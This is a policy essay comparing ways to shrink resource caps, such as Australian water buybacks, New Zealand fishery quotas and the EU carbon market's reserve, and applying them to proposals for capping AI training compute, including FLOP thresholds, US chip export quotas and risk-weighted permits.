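By the end of 2019, purchases had recovered about 1,230 gigalitres of water and infrastructure projects almost 700, including 255 from upgrades on farms. In a farm upgrade, the government pays for an improvement such as automated irrigation or a better storage dam, and the farmer gives up part of a water entitlement in return. One programme paid up to 1.75 times the market value of the water.

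Upgrades became even more expensive for the extra 450 gigalitres. An independent panel conducting the second statutory review of the fund for this water estimated that recovering all of it through efficiency measures alone would cost A$3.4 billion to A$10.8 billion, according to Utility Magazine's *Hidden WESA report predicts target failure*. That is A$7,600 to A$24,000 per megalitre. The government paid about A$6,800 per megalitre in its 2023 tender and about A$5,000 in a large purchase in 2026. The comparison is rough because these prices cover different catchments and kinds of entitlement, but a Parliament of Australia briefing also cites evidence that purchases are "by far the quickest and most cost-effective way" to recover water.

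Governments paid the higher price to protect irrigation districts. When a farmer sells water to the government, the district may grow less, and local packing sheds and contractors may lose business. Keith Pitt, a former water minister, told Parliament that buybacks were "bad for regional communities" (Pitt, *Questions without notice*). An upgrade, by contrast, was supposed to let a farm grow as much with less water.

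Whittle and colleagues at ABARES, the federal government's agricultural economics bureau, report that upgrades raised participating farms' irrigation income by about 25 per cent per megalitre used. Each megalitre was then worth more to those farms, so they bought more water and increased their use by an estimated 23 per cent. Because total extraction was capped, the additional water had to come from other irrigators.

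ABARES estimated that all the water recovered by 2019 would raise the yearly price of water in the southern Basin by an average of A$72 per megalitre if the conditions of the previous 14 years recurred. If the government had bought the water it obtained through farm upgrades, the increase would have been A$63. For each unit of water recovered, farm upgrades raised the price about twice as much as purchases did. The policy meant to protect irrigation districts therefore made water more expensive for irrigators who didn't get an upgrade.

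Upgrades to shared channels and pipes avoid this problem, because the environment receives only water that would otherwise have leaked or evaporated. One pipe project in New South Wales saved 12 gigalitres. But it isn't clear how many more such projects are possible or what they would cost.

Another method is to buy out a whole group of farms and disconnect them from the irrigation network, which spares the remaining users the cost of a half-used system. In 2019 the government bought 851 megalitres from fruit and vegetable growers along the Lower Darling for A$36 million. That is about A$42,000 per megalitre, though the growers gave up more than their water.

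Whittle and colleagues suggest pairing cheaper buybacks with spending on regional development. If an entitlement is worth A$4,000 per megalitre, recovering a megalitre through an upgrade at 1.75 times that value would cost the government A$7,000. It could instead buy the water for A$4,000 and spend the other A$3,000 in the local town, where the money would also reach people who own no irrigated land.

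### The 2023 tender

By the end of 2022 the government was 49.2 gigalitres short of its main target. In March 2023 it opened a tender to buy 44.3 gigalitres from rights holders in six catchments. The rest of the shortfall was in the Australian Capital Territory, where a government body owns the water rights. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) later examined the tender in detail.

The department received 251 offers. It scored them by price, average yield and usefulness to the environment, and compared each price with independent valuations. It rejected 84 offers at this stage, many because the holders wanted far more than the top valuation. It later approved 38 offers as they stood and 57 for negotiation, and negotiated lower prices on 33 of the 57.

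By January 2025 the tender had produced 77 contracts to buy 21.62 gigalitres a year for A$147.7 million. These purchases closed the gap in only two of the six catchments and left about 23 gigalitres to recover in the other four. The department paid no more than the asking price in 76 of the 77 purchases, but it paid more than the top market valuation in 56.

ANAO accepted that the department had shown value for money. Market valuations are a weak guide where few people trade, and the government needed water from those particular catchments. The two valuers it used in each catchment disagreed by more than 10 per cent about at least one type of entitlement, even after meeting to compare methods. But the government had also published how much water it wanted in each catchment, and sellers are likely to ask high prices when they know a buyer has a target and few places to meet it. The department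 has since started using reserve prices, and its new guidelines let officials consider the cost of running another tender when deciding whether to reject an offer.

ANAO's main criticism was that, although the department could count the water it had bought, its evaluation framework did not let it accurately measure how much the purchases had contributed to the policy's aims.

### The extra 450 gigalitres

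Until 2023 the government could recover this water only through efficiency projects that met strict social and economic conditions, and by May 2022 it had recovered only two gigalitres. Scimex's *Murray River report confirms 450GL target won't be met* reported that the second statutory review concluded the programme then running would produce only about 60 gigalitres.

The 2023 Act allowed purchases and moved the deadline from June 2024 to 31 December 2027. The minister must now take "all reasonable steps" to reach 450 gigalitres by then, according to a draft framework from the water department, DCCEEW. In 2024 the department held a tender for up to 70 gigalitres in the southern Basin, and more than 1,000 willing sellers responded, according to DCCEEW's *More than 1,000 willing sellers respond to Basin tender towards 450*. They offered far more water than the department wanted. But the two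 tenders of 2024–25 led to purchases of only 49.9 gigalitres, according to a submission from the rice growers' association, RGA (2025).

Some of the progress toward the 450-gigalitre target came from accounting changes. In February 2025 the minister reassigned to it 78.2 gigalitres that the government had recovered beyond what the main target required. This raised the total without moving any more water from irrigators to the rivers.

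In June 2026 the government bought almost 86 gigalitres of water for more than A$430 million, or about A$5,000 per megalitre (Narrandera Argus, *RAMJO says $430 million water buyback shows Basin communities being ignored*). The seller was a company associated with an Australian pension fund, according to *Labor’s water buybacks driving up food prices for every Australian family* (Narrandera Argus). The purchase took the total past 380 gigalitres, and water minister Murray Watt said the government was on track for 400 gigalitres by December (Shepparton News). In early December the government announced plans to buy another 45 gigalitres, including 10 from the northern Basin (Crosby, 2026, *'Enough's enough'*).

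The government has therefore come close to the target, but at a higher cost than it budgeted for. Parliament set up the fund for this water in 2014 with A$1.775 billion, or about A$3,900 for each of the 450,000 megalitres. In 2025 the third statutory review found that the task would take another A$1.3 billion, according to the National Irrigators' Council's *Outcome Review needed as $1.3 billion buyback blowout looms* (2025). Together the two sums come to about A$6,800 per megalitre, although the fund also pays for works that help water reach floodplains. The government's announcement, DCCEEW's *Independent report confirms Basin Plan environmental targets within reach*, emphasised the panel's finding that current programmes could recover all or most of the water by the end of 2027. Both findings may be right, since the programmes could succeed with the extra funding.

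The government's purchases probably raise the price it pays. In its market report for 2024–25, the consultancy Ricardo identified federal buying as a major source of upward pressure on entitlement prices. The rice growers argue that later purchases will cost more than the 49.9 gigalitres did. The price in the June 2026 deal was lower than in the 2023 tender, but the difference may reflect who was selling and what they sold. One large seller in the busier southern market may cost less to deal with than dozens of small ones further north, and its entitlements may yield water less reliably.

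### Offsets that didn't arrive

The 605 gigalitres of offset projects are a bigger risk to the budget. In 2018 the government stopped trying to recover this water from irrigators because the states had promised works that would make it unnecessary. A project might, for example, reduce evaporation from a water storage or change how a river is operated so that a smaller release has the same environmental benefit. The lower target took effect long before most of the works existed.

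By 2025 the states had completed 13 projects, worth an estimated 290 gigalitres. The Narrandera Argus article *Labor dumps Basin water projects in favour of more buybacks* reports that in July 2026 officials confirmed the withdrawal of 14 others that would not be ready by the 31 December deadline. Basin ministers expect the projects to fall short by 255 to 355 gigalitres. The Murray–Darling Basin Authority, which oversees the plan, has until the end of December to compare promised and actual savings, and governments will then have to recover the difference.

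At A$5,000 to A$6,800 per megalitre, buying this water would cost between A$1.3 billion and A$2.4 billion. The price could well be higher, because the government has already bought a great deal of water in this market. Crosby reports that the opposition blames the government for the failed projects and says the minister has refused to rule out more buybacks.

Irrigators have some reason to feel cheated, since governments told them these projects would spare them further losses. But they also kept water for years because of promised projects that nobody had built. The government could have avoided this by lowering the target only as each project began to deliver savings.

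### Separating drought from buybacks

Water has become more expensive since the buybacks began, and many irrigators blame the government. But the climate has also become drier. The Basin Authority estimates that average inflows to the River Murray over the 20 years to about 2020 were almost 50 per cent lower than in the previous century. Farmers have also planted large areas of almonds, which need water every year.

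Whittle and colleagues used an economic model to separate these causes. They estimated that water recovery raised the price of water by an average of A$47 per megalitre between 2005–06 and 2018–19, compared with a scenario with the same rainfall, crops and commodity prices but no recovery. The increase was small at first and grew as the government acquired more water. The higher estimate of A$72 applies the full amount recovered by 2019 to every year of the period.

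Weather affected prices much more than recovery did. With or without recovery, water cost about three times as much in dry years as in typical years, a difference of roughly A$390 per megalitre. Demand from almond growers had added about A$25 since 2005–06, and ABARES expected it to add another A$15 as trees already planted matured. So recovery has raised prices noticeably, but drought accounts for most of the increase irrigators face in dry years.

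These are estimates from a model, and the government has recovered several hundred gigalitres more since 2019. A higher price benefits irrigators with more water than they need, because their entitlements become more valuable and they can sell allocations for more, but it hurts those who buy most of their water each year. Some of them sold their entitlements to the government and expected to buy allocations cheaply.

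### What irrigation towns lose

The strongest complaints come from towns that depend on irrigation. A group of councils in southern New South Wales argues that water recovery has left users in the connected southern rivers with 37 per cent less water, weakened irrigation districts and cut rice and dairy production. (Whittle and colleagues' figure of 20 per cent covers the whole Basin and stops in 2019.) Rob Houghton, a grower at Leeton, told Crosby that his town was "under siege".

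Cotton Australia, an industry body, estimates that a megalitre of water produces roughly A$1,000 worth of cotton. Yet Ricardo found that a megalitre cost an average of only A$115 to A$177 in the main southern markets in 2024–25. A grower who lost a megalitre could buy another at about that price. One who chose not to had probably been earning little more than that price from the water, after other costs. Most of the rest of the A$1,000 covers costs such as seed, fuel, machinery and labour.

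Much of the dispute is about what happens to that other money. If the mechanic and the fuel supplier find new customers, the town loses little when a field goes unwatered. They probably would in a city, but they may not in a small town that depends on one or two crops, and the loss there could be several times what the water was worth to the farmer. The parliamentary briefing accepts that reduced water use can harm communities, especially small and remote ones that depend on irrigation.

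The remaining irrigators may also have to pay more to maintain their channels, because fewer users share a channel's fixed costs when scattered farms along it sell their water and disconnect. Australians call this the "Swiss cheese" effect. The Productivity Commission wrote in 2010 that it was unclear whether this risk was substantial. Irrigation companies can charge departing farms an exit fee, and some neighbours welcome the chance to buy the land.

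The effect of buybacks on jobs is harder to measure than their effect on prices. Machines have reduced the need for farm workers, and people have been leaving country towns for cities for decades, so a town that shrank after buybacks may have shrunk without them. When the department was planning its 2023 tender, ABARES advised it not to choose among offers by their effect on towns, because the available data could not show the effect of a single purchase and trade would probably undo any attempt to protect a particular place. For example, if the government avoided buying from farms near Leeton, those farms could still sell their allocations to almond growers downstream.

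ABARES also argued that governments had considered the social and economic costs when they set the overall target in 2012. That does little to help a town that has lost more than its share. Because the payment for an entitlement goes to the seller rather than the town, the government has created a A$300 million programme for affected communities, and in December 2026 it promised another A$50 million. The councils had called the original amount grossly inadequate, and the third statutory review found it too early to judge the programme's results.

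### Whether the rivers need more

The rivers were in poor condition when the plan began. An audit the Basin Authority published in 2015 rated 21 of the Basin's 23 catchments as poor or very poor. Whittle and colleagues report some improvement from the recovered water, including more fish and a slower decline in waterbirds.

In 2026 the Basin Authority has been carrying out the first full review of the plan. The Victorian Farmers Federation, which wants purchases to stop, cites the Authority's own discussion paper. The paper found that recovering the remaining water, about 550 gigalitres, would marginally improve only 13 of 115 environmental indicators, according to FreshPlaza's *VFF calls to halt water buybacks over limited gains*.

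This might mean that the rivers already have nearly enough water, or that too little of it reaches the floodplains. Officials often can't release enough to reach them without flooding private land. The plan includes projects to raise the limits on releases, mostly through agreements with landholders. The parliamentary briefing calls these projects critical to benefiting from the extra 450 gigalitres, but in December 2024 the Basin Authority saw little chance of finishing them on time. Some of the new water may do little good until they are complete. That supports spending more on delivery, as the councils and farmers' groups want. It is weaker evidence for ending purchases permanently, because the same water could do more once it can reach the floodplains.

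The safe level of extraction may also be falling. Early findings from the review point to a hotter and drier Basin, and the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* recommends that governments consider adjusting the diversion limits for climate change. Lower limits would create a new gap between what irrigators may take and what the rivers can safely supply, just as the government finishes closing the old one. The federal opposition's policy is to buy no more water. A separate review of the Water Act published its interim report on 5 November 2026 and is due to finish in February, according to New England Times' *Basin review names urgent reforms* (2026).

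## Caps that can shrink without buying rights back

A government can lower a cap without a buyback if its rules let it reduce existing rights, issue fewer new ones or cancel some when they change hands. Somebody still loses income when use has to fall. The system's design determines who loses it, how fast the cap can shrink and how easily the people who lose income can block the reduction.

### Share rights in New Zealand's fisheries

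New Zealand has tried both fixed-quantity rights and share rights in the same fisheries. According to Fisheries New Zealand, a 1983 law removed many part-time fishers from the industry without compensation, which saved the government a good deal of money and caused those fishers significant losses. The government then gave the remaining boat owners individual transferable quotas, which are tradable rights to catch a certain amount of a species. It based these quotas on each boat's catches in the 1981/82 to 1983/84 fishing seasons.

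Quotas that matched past catches would have been too large. According to Sissenwine's *ITQs in New Zealand*, the government spent NZ$42.4 million buying some back, then cut the rest proportionally to fit the total catches that preliminary stock assessments suggested. Fishermen sold their catch histories for less than their full value because no market for quota existed yet, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *The evolution of fisheries management in New Zealand*.

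The quotas that took effect on 1 October 1986 were permanent rights to catch fixed weights of fish. The government planned to correct mistakes by trading quota at market prices, selling more if a stock turned out to be larger than expected and buying some back if it was smaller. Suppose holders have quota for 1,000 tonnes of a species, and a new assessment shows that the fleet can safely catch only 700. If permanent quota costs NZ$5,000 a tonne, the government has to spend at least NZ$1.5 million to buy back the other 300 tonnes, and the price will probably rise as it buys. It has to do this for every species whose stock it overestimated.

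On 1 April 1990 the government redefined the quotas as percentages:

holder's catch limit this year = holder's share × total allowable catch this year

A company with 50 of the 1,000 tonnes now holds 5 per cent. When officials cut the total to 700 tonnes, the company's limit falls to 35 tonnes, and the government pays nothing. If the stock recovers and the total rises to 1,200 tonnes, the company may catch 60 tonnes without buying more quota.

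Under the fixed quotas, taxpayers bore the risk that a stock would turn out to be small. Since 1990, quota holders have borne it, and they also gain if the stock grows. Such a switch deprives holders of a kind of insurance, the promise to buy quota at market prices. If there is a 30 per cent chance that officials will need to cut a catch by 30 per cent, that promise is worth about 9 per cent of the quota's value, so holders can reasonably ask for something in return. A government that issues shares from the start avoids this problem because holders have no such promise to give up.

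Cuts to share rights can take effect in the next season, and they reduce every holder's allocation by the same percentage. That can be hard on small operators. If a boat has to catch 40 tonnes to cover its costs and its quota falls to 35, the owner has to buy more quota or sell out.

When rights are shares of a cap, a government can lower the cap without paying holders, but it may still decide to pay. Water entitlements in the Murray–Darling Basin are shares, and Australia has spent billions of dollars buying them. Its 2004 water agreement had left irrigators to bear the cost of drought and climate change but made governments responsible for losses from policy changes. If the rights set out such a division in advance, holders at least know which cuts to plan for.

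### Withdrawing a surplus automatically

The European Union's carbon market covers power stations, factories, airlines and ships. A company must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can't use that allowance again. Governments issue new allowances every year, some free and some by auction. They can therefore shrink the total by issuing fewer next year, without taking any that companies already hold.

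EU governments issued too many allowances in the first phase of the emissions trading scheme, from 2005 to 2007. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3 per cent below the allowances issued. Some of this gap may have come from companies cutting emissions because allowances had a price, but politics also contributed. According to *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007), a report by the wind industry group EWEA, the European Commission believed it had to make concessions to heavy lobbying to get the scheme started.

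A small excess of allowances was enough to make the price collapse. Companies couldn't save first-phase allowances for use after 2007, so an allowance had value only if they might run short before then. Traders expected a shortage until several countries reported low emissions for 2005. The price then fell from €30 on 24 April 2006 to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). It recovered a little and then declined towards zero, as Energy Risk's *Phase II takes shape* describes.

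Governments' draft plans for 2008 to 2012 were generous too. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006) found that the plans would issue more allowances than companies would need if emissions followed their past trend. They estimated a 15 per cent chance that emissions would stay below the cap even without a carbon price. Companies could also use credits from projects that cut emissions abroad. With an expected 100 million tonnes of these credits a year, supply would exceed demand even without a carbon price in half of the cases.

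The financial crisis of 2008 then reduced emissions, but the cap stayed the same. By the end of 2012 companies had about 1.75 billion unused allowances, according to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), and this time they could keep them. About 1.1 billion foreign credits contributed to this surplus, because each credit a company used in place of an allowance left it with an allowance to save.

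In 2015, when an allowance cost well under €10, the European Union agreed to create the Market Stability Reserve, as Budín (2026) recounts in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. It has operated since 2019. Each year the Commission counts the unused allowances in circulation. Under the rules it applied in June 2026, what happens next depends on that number, *N*:

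- If *N* is above 1,096 million, governments hold back 24 per cent of *N* from their auctions over 12 months and put them in the reserve.
- If *N* is between 833 million and 1,096 million, they hold back *N* − 833 million.
- If *N* is between 400 million and 833 million, they do nothing.
- If *N* is below 400 million, they auction 100 million from the reserve.

Both formulas give about 263 million at the upper threshold of 1,096 million, which prevents a sudden jump between them. The wide middle band leaves companies with some spare allowances, which power companies need because they often sell electricity long before they generate it.

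The count for 2025 shows how the rules work. Since 2013 the total supply, including the allowances saved from earlier years and some foreign credits, had been 20,592,877,431. Companies had used 19,568,644,185 for their emissions, and 739,044 had been voluntarily cancelled. That left

*N* = 20,592,877,431 − 19,569,383,229 = 1,023,494,202

This is in the second band, so governments will hold back 1,023,494,202 − 833,000,000 = 190,494,202 allowances between September 2026 and August 2027. The year before, *N* was about 1,148 million, and they had to hold back 275.5 million under the 24 per cent rule. The withdrawal gets smaller as the surplus shrinks.

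Putting allowances in the reserve only delays their sale, but another rule cancels any the reserve holds above 400 million. By the end of 2024 this rule had removed 3.2 billion allowances, according to a Commission statement carried by Emirates7. Buying that many at €10 each would have cost €32 billion, and such large purchases would have raised the price.

Governments bear part of the cost because they have fewer allowances to sell. *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of €95 per allowance for 2026–30, at which 190 million allowances would bring in about €18 billion. Governments probably lose less than this, since scarcity raises the price of the allowances they do sell. Companies that need to buy allowances pay that higher price, while companies with spare allowances gain, including any that received too many for free.

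The reserve also reacts slowly. The count at the end of 2025 determines how many allowances governments withhold until August 2027, even if a recession begins in the meantime. The rules also respond only to unused allowances, so they can't correct a cap that is too high if companies use all the allowances it permits. In the example of the river with 1,000 units of rights, 800 units of pumping and a safe level of 700, rules like these could remove the 200 units of latent rights but wouldn't reduce the 100 units of overuse.

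### The 2026 dispute over cancellation

In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances, so that governments would have more to release if prices rose sharply. Politicians had been calling for the European Union to weaken or suspend the carbon market, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul* reported that the European Parliament wanted to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 650 million allowances. National governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then use a threshold of 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal*.

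They agreed on 700 million in October. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, but national governments still had to adopt it formally, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*.

The change could matter as early as 1 January 2027. The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, and withdrawals for that year come to about 247 million, so it will hold about 647 million on that date if nothing else changes. Under the old threshold, the 247 million above 400 million would be cancelled. If the new threshold is in force by then, none will be cancelled, and governments could sell them later.

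### Cancelling part of each right sold

Another way to shrink the total is skimming, in which the government cancels part of every right that changes hands. The Netherlands uses it to limit manure, which contains phosphate that can pollute rivers and lakes. Since 2018 Dutch dairy farms have needed rights to cover the phosphate their cattle produce. The government based these rights on the size of each herd on 2 July 2015, the day it announced the plan, so farmers couldn't gain rights by buying more cows afterwards. Farms without enough land to absorb their manure got 8.3 per cent less. When a farm sold rights, the government at first cancelled 10 per cent of them, and it has cancelled a larger share in later years.

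Skimming is slow because it depends on trade. If holders sell a fraction *τ* of all rights each year and the government cancels a fraction *s* of what they sell, then after *t* years

rights remaining = initial rights × (1 − *sτ*)^*t*

Suppose holders sell 5 per cent of their rights each year. With a 10 per cent skim, the total falls by 0.5 per cent a year, so it would take about 71 years to reduce the river's rights from 1,000 units to 700. With a 30 per cent skim, it would take about 24 years. An immediate cut of 8.3 per cent reduces the total by as much as 17 years of skimming at 10 per cent.

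A higher rate also discourages trade. With a 30 per cent skim, a buyer who wants 70 units has to pay for 100. The sale makes sense only if each unit is worth at least 43 per cent more to the buyer than to the seller, so many useful trades won't happen. The buyer and seller share the loss, and a holder who never trades loses nothing.

The trades that do happen can increase use. If a farm sells an idle right to 100 units and the government cancels 10, the buyer can pump the other 90. Total rights fall by 10 units, but pumping rises by 90 unless something else limits it. Skimming therefore seems best suited to removing a small excess of rights that people are already using. It can't do much about an urgent shortage.

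### Rights that expire

A government can also sell rights that last for a limited time and stagger their terms so they don't all end at once. If the river has 1,000 units of ten-year rights and a tenth of them expire each year, officials can reduce the total to 700 in three years by not replacing expired rights. With five-year terms, they could do it in two.

Buyers pay less for rights they know will expire. When a farmer's ten-year right ends, he has received what he paid for. But he may have to stop farming if others outbid him for a new one, so the users who need new rights bear the loss.

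Short terms allow faster cuts, but they make it risky to invest in anything that lasts longer than the right. An orchard may need 20 years to repay its cost. A permit to run AI chips could be much shorter, because newer chips make old ones less competitive within a few years. The building and its power supply last longer, though.

Expiry also fails if everyone expects renewal. American television licences last no more than eight years, but stations could normally expect to renew them, and the Federal Communications Commission paid stations for their frequencies in its spectrum auction. A government should hold regular auctions and let some holders lose, to make the expiry date believable.

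### Rights kept in reserve

When officials don't know the safe level, they can issue fewer rights than their best estimate of it and keep the rest in reserve. Suppose they think a river's safe level is equally likely to be anywhere between 600 and 800 units. If they issue 700 units, there is a 50 per cent chance that they have issued too many. If they issue 620, the chance is 10 per cent. They can release the other 80 units later if new measurements suggest that the safe level is at least 700.

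Issuing more rights later is easier than taking rights back, so it makes sense to start with a low limit when overuse would do lasting harm. If the limit is too low, people must wait for officials to release water they could have used safely. In the example, if the safe level is 780 units, the initial limit leaves 160 units unused.

Users also have a reason to press for the release of the reserve, and its rules may allow this when prices rise. The European Union's second carbon market, for heating and road fuel, is due to start fully in 2028. A provisional deal would let officials release 40 million allowances, up from 20 million, when the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*. This would protect drivers and households from high prices. But a high price is a poor reason to release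 rights if the reserve exists because the safe level might be low.

### Cuts announced in advance

A government can publish a schedule under which the cap falls every year. The first European carbon market works this way. Its cap falls by a fixed percentage of a base amount, so it declines in a straight line:

cap after *t* years = starting cap − *t* × yearly rate × base amount

If the river's cap starts at 1,000 units and shrinks each year by 4.4 per cent of a fixed base of 1,000 units, it loses 44 units a year and falls below 700 in the seventh year. At 1.7 per cent, this takes 18 years.

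A schedule of cuts gives users time to adapt and lowers the price of rights. If a right earns $10 a year now but will shrink by 5 per cent each year, a buyer with a discount rate of 5 per cent will pay about $100 for it, compared with $200 for one that never shrinks. Existing holders lose money when the government announces the schedule, but later buyers pay a price that already reflects the cuts.

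The main danger is that the government will change the schedule. The rate of reduction for the European cap is 4.3 per cent for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 per cent from 2028, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments interested in carbon markets. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the rate to 3.7 per cent for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 per cent after that. The Commission argues in its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) that keeping the present rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, sooner than European climate law requires.

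Graichen and colleagues, at a German research institute, calculate that the slower rate would raise the total cap for 2031 to 2040 by 1.6 billion allowances, or 45 per cent. The Commission would also issue 250 million allowances to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air and 400 million to fund industrial investment. With the existing surplus and the reserve, total supply would be about 7.3 billion. Emissions consistent with the 2040 target would need only about 5.4 billion, so supply would exceed demand by 35 per cent. They acknowledge that the reserve would keep many of those allowances off the market, but the proposal would halve the reserve's maximum intake rate to 12 per cent and stop the cancellation of allowances.

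The proposal isn't law yet. Parliament's industry committee failed to agree on a position in November, and the environment committee moved its vote from 1 to 7 December, according to Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*. Companies that have invested in cleaner factories could lose out if the proposal passes, because they were counting on a tighter cap and more expensive allowances.

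### Firm and interruptible rights

Some farmers can go a season without water more easily than others. A wheat farmer can leave a field unplanted in a dry year, but an orchard owner who stops watering may lose the trees. A government can serve both by selling firm rights, which holders can use in almost any year, and cheaper interruptible rights, which officials can suspend when supply is short.

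Suppose the river can safely supply 700 units in four years out of five and 500 in the fifth. The government issues 500 units of firm rights and 200 of interruptible ones. In a dry year it suspends all the interruptible rights, and firm holders keep pumping. If water is worth $10 a unit, an interruptible unit is worth $8 a year on average, so its buyer pays about a fifth less than for a firm one. With ordinary share rights, every holder, including the orchard owners, would have to cut their use by 29 per cent in a dry year.

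The cut can take effect as soon as officials order it, provided they can measure use and enforce the order. But the design is meant for temporary shortages. If the safe level falls permanently to 450 units, the firm rights alone exceed it. After long periods without a shortage, holders of interruptible rights may also plant trees, and they will then plead hardship when officials tell them to stop using water.

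### The fight over the cap

Designs that avoid compensation can make holders resist a lower cap more strongly. A fisherman who gets the full market price for surrendered quota has little reason to oppose the cut. If his quota shrinks without payment, he loses money and may spend more on lobbying against the cut. A company with a right to 5 per cent of a fishery's catch gains 15 tonnes a year if it persuades officials to set the total at 1,000 tonnes instead of the planned 700. Share rights can therefore shift the dispute from compensation to the science used to set the cap.

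This is a serious objection, and the European experience supports it. Lobbying helped loosen the first caps, and in 2026 governments proposed weakening the rules again when companies complained about costs. Officials can raise this kind of cap, as well as lower it, without spending money.

But not all holders want a higher cap. A company with spare allowances loses when the cap rises, as the collapse of the European allowance price in 2006 showed, and fishermen with lasting shares of the catch may accept a smaller catch now to have more fish later. Buybacks don't prevent lobbying either, since holders can lobby for higher prices or an end to the purchases, as they have in Australia.

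Whether a cap shrinks depends a lot on what happens if nobody acts. Opponents can block a cut by delaying the decision if a minister has to approve it each year, but they have to change the law if it already contains a schedule of cuts. When the Commission wanted to end cancellation indefinitely, Parliament and national governments kept it but raised the threshold. The automatic rule may have limited the retreat, though it didn't prevent it.

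Lobbying is likely to work best where the safe level is hardest to measure. Officials can defend a catch limit with surveys of the fish stock, but a regulator of AI compute would have much weaker evidence for any particular cap. A schedule of cuts agreed before companies hold valuable permits would therefore be especially useful.

| Design | Who bears the loss | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
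| Share rights | All holders, in proportion | Next season or year | Holders lobby over the cap |
| Automatic withdrawal | Governments that sell rights, and companies that need to buy them | One to two years | Removes unused rights but can't correct a cap that is too high |
| Skimming | Buyers and sellers of rights | Decades at modest rates | Discourages trade and can bring idle rights into use |
| Expiring rights | Users who need new rights when theirs end | Depends on the length of the term | Holders expect renewal |
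| Unissued reserve | Would-be users who have to wait | Immediate, because the rights were never issued | Pressure to release the reserve |
| Pre-announced cuts | Holders at the time of the announcement | Set by the schedule | Governments can change the schedule |
| Interruptible rights | Holders who paid less for weaker rights | Days to a season | Can't solve a permanent shortage alone |

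## Proposals to cap AI compute and how they would assign rights

No government has issued rights to a limited total of AI compute, so governments can still choose any design for shrinking a cap. The published proposals differ in what they would limit and who would get the first rights. Some use terms from carbon markets but would not fix a total.

### Thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold.

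An H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its rated speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the European threshold in about a month, and 100,000 chips would reach the American ones in the same time. Any number of developers may pass these thresholds if they accept the duties that follow.

The European law also contains a form of grandfathering. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before that date. This gave developers a reason to release a model in July 2025 rather than September, though the advantage was probably small because models go out of date so fast.

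The exemption is much narrower than the one the American Clean Air Act gave to old power plants. It covers particular models and ends on a fixed date. A company can't use it to train a new model, and it is unlikely to become an asset that later buyers pay for and defend.

### The American chip quotas of 2025

The United States came closer to rationing compute in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Rhodium Group described it as the most comprehensive American attempt so far to regulate global access to computing power. The rule used export controls, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips.

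The US AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries each received an allocation for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 H100s. India, with 1.4 billion people, received the same allocation as Malta, with about half a million. A government could double its country's allocation by signing a technology security agreement with the United States.

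These allocations are the closest any government's regulations have come to a system of national compute rights, but they did not cap a country's total compute. Small orders did not count against them, and approved data-centre operators had separate limits.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The government paid nobody, because the allocations had not yet taken effect. Withdrawing them three years later would have been harder if countries had built data centres expecting more chips.

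### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for those runs and could trade them. The number of permits would depend on the developer's safeguards as well as the size of the run:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier, which would be lower for a developer with good security and a low risk of misuse. Christoph does not give values for it, so the following numbers are invented.

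Suppose a regulator auctions 1,000 permits for the year, and each permit covers 10²⁴ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. Lab A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 400 permits to use 500 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lab B has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 600 permits to use 400 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If permits cost $1 million each, Lab B could save $120 million on permits by improving its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.2. The main attraction of the scheme is that safety work would have a direct financial return.

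But a fixed number of permits no longer fixes the amount of compute:

total compute = permits issued / average multiplier

where the average is weighted by each developer's compute. In the example, 1,000 permits cover 900 units. If B also gets its multiplier down to 0.8, the same permits cover 1,250 units, 39 per cent more. That is fine if the multipliers measure risk accurately, because the labs are then doing more training at the same total risk. If evaluators are too generous, it is over-allocation, and it happens without the regulator issuing a single extra permit. An error that lowers every multiplier from 1 to 0.8 lets developers use a quarter more compute.

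Developers would have a strong reason to press for such errors. Christoph compares the scheme to bank capital rules, which require more capital against riskier assets, and acknowledges that those rules have similar measurement and gaming problems. A regulator could guard against this by also limiting unweighted compute. In the example, a limit of 1,000 units would stop the total from reaching 1,250, however good the evaluations looked.

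Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. If a developer could save $100 million by not buying 100 permits, and had a 10 per cent chance of being caught in an audit, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Even then, a fine wouldn't undo the training of a dangerous model. Developers might also split a large run into pieces that each fall below the threshold, a problem Christoph recognises.

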